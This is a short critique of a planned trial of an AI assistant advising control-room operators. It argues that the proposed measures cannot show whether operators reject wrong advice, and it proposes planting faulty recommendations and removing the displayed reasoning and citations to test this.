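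Mermer and colleagues plan a laboratory trial followed by a pilot in the control room, but report no results. They intend to measure how often operators rate the advice as correct, how long diagnosis takes, how many manual interventions each shift needs, and how operators rate their workload and trust. None of these measures would show whether operators reject wrong advice. An operator who accepted every suggestion would diagnose faults faster and intervene less, and might rate wrong advice as correct because she believed it.

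The laboratory trial could fill this gap. The FIT experts could plant wrong recommendations among the right ones, for example by giving the assistant an obsolete procedure or a frozen reading, and count how many of each kind operators accept. They could repeat the trial without the chain of thought or the citations to find out which parts of the display help. With 25 wrong recommendations for each of ten operators, the standard error of the acceptance rate would be about three percentage points or slightly more.
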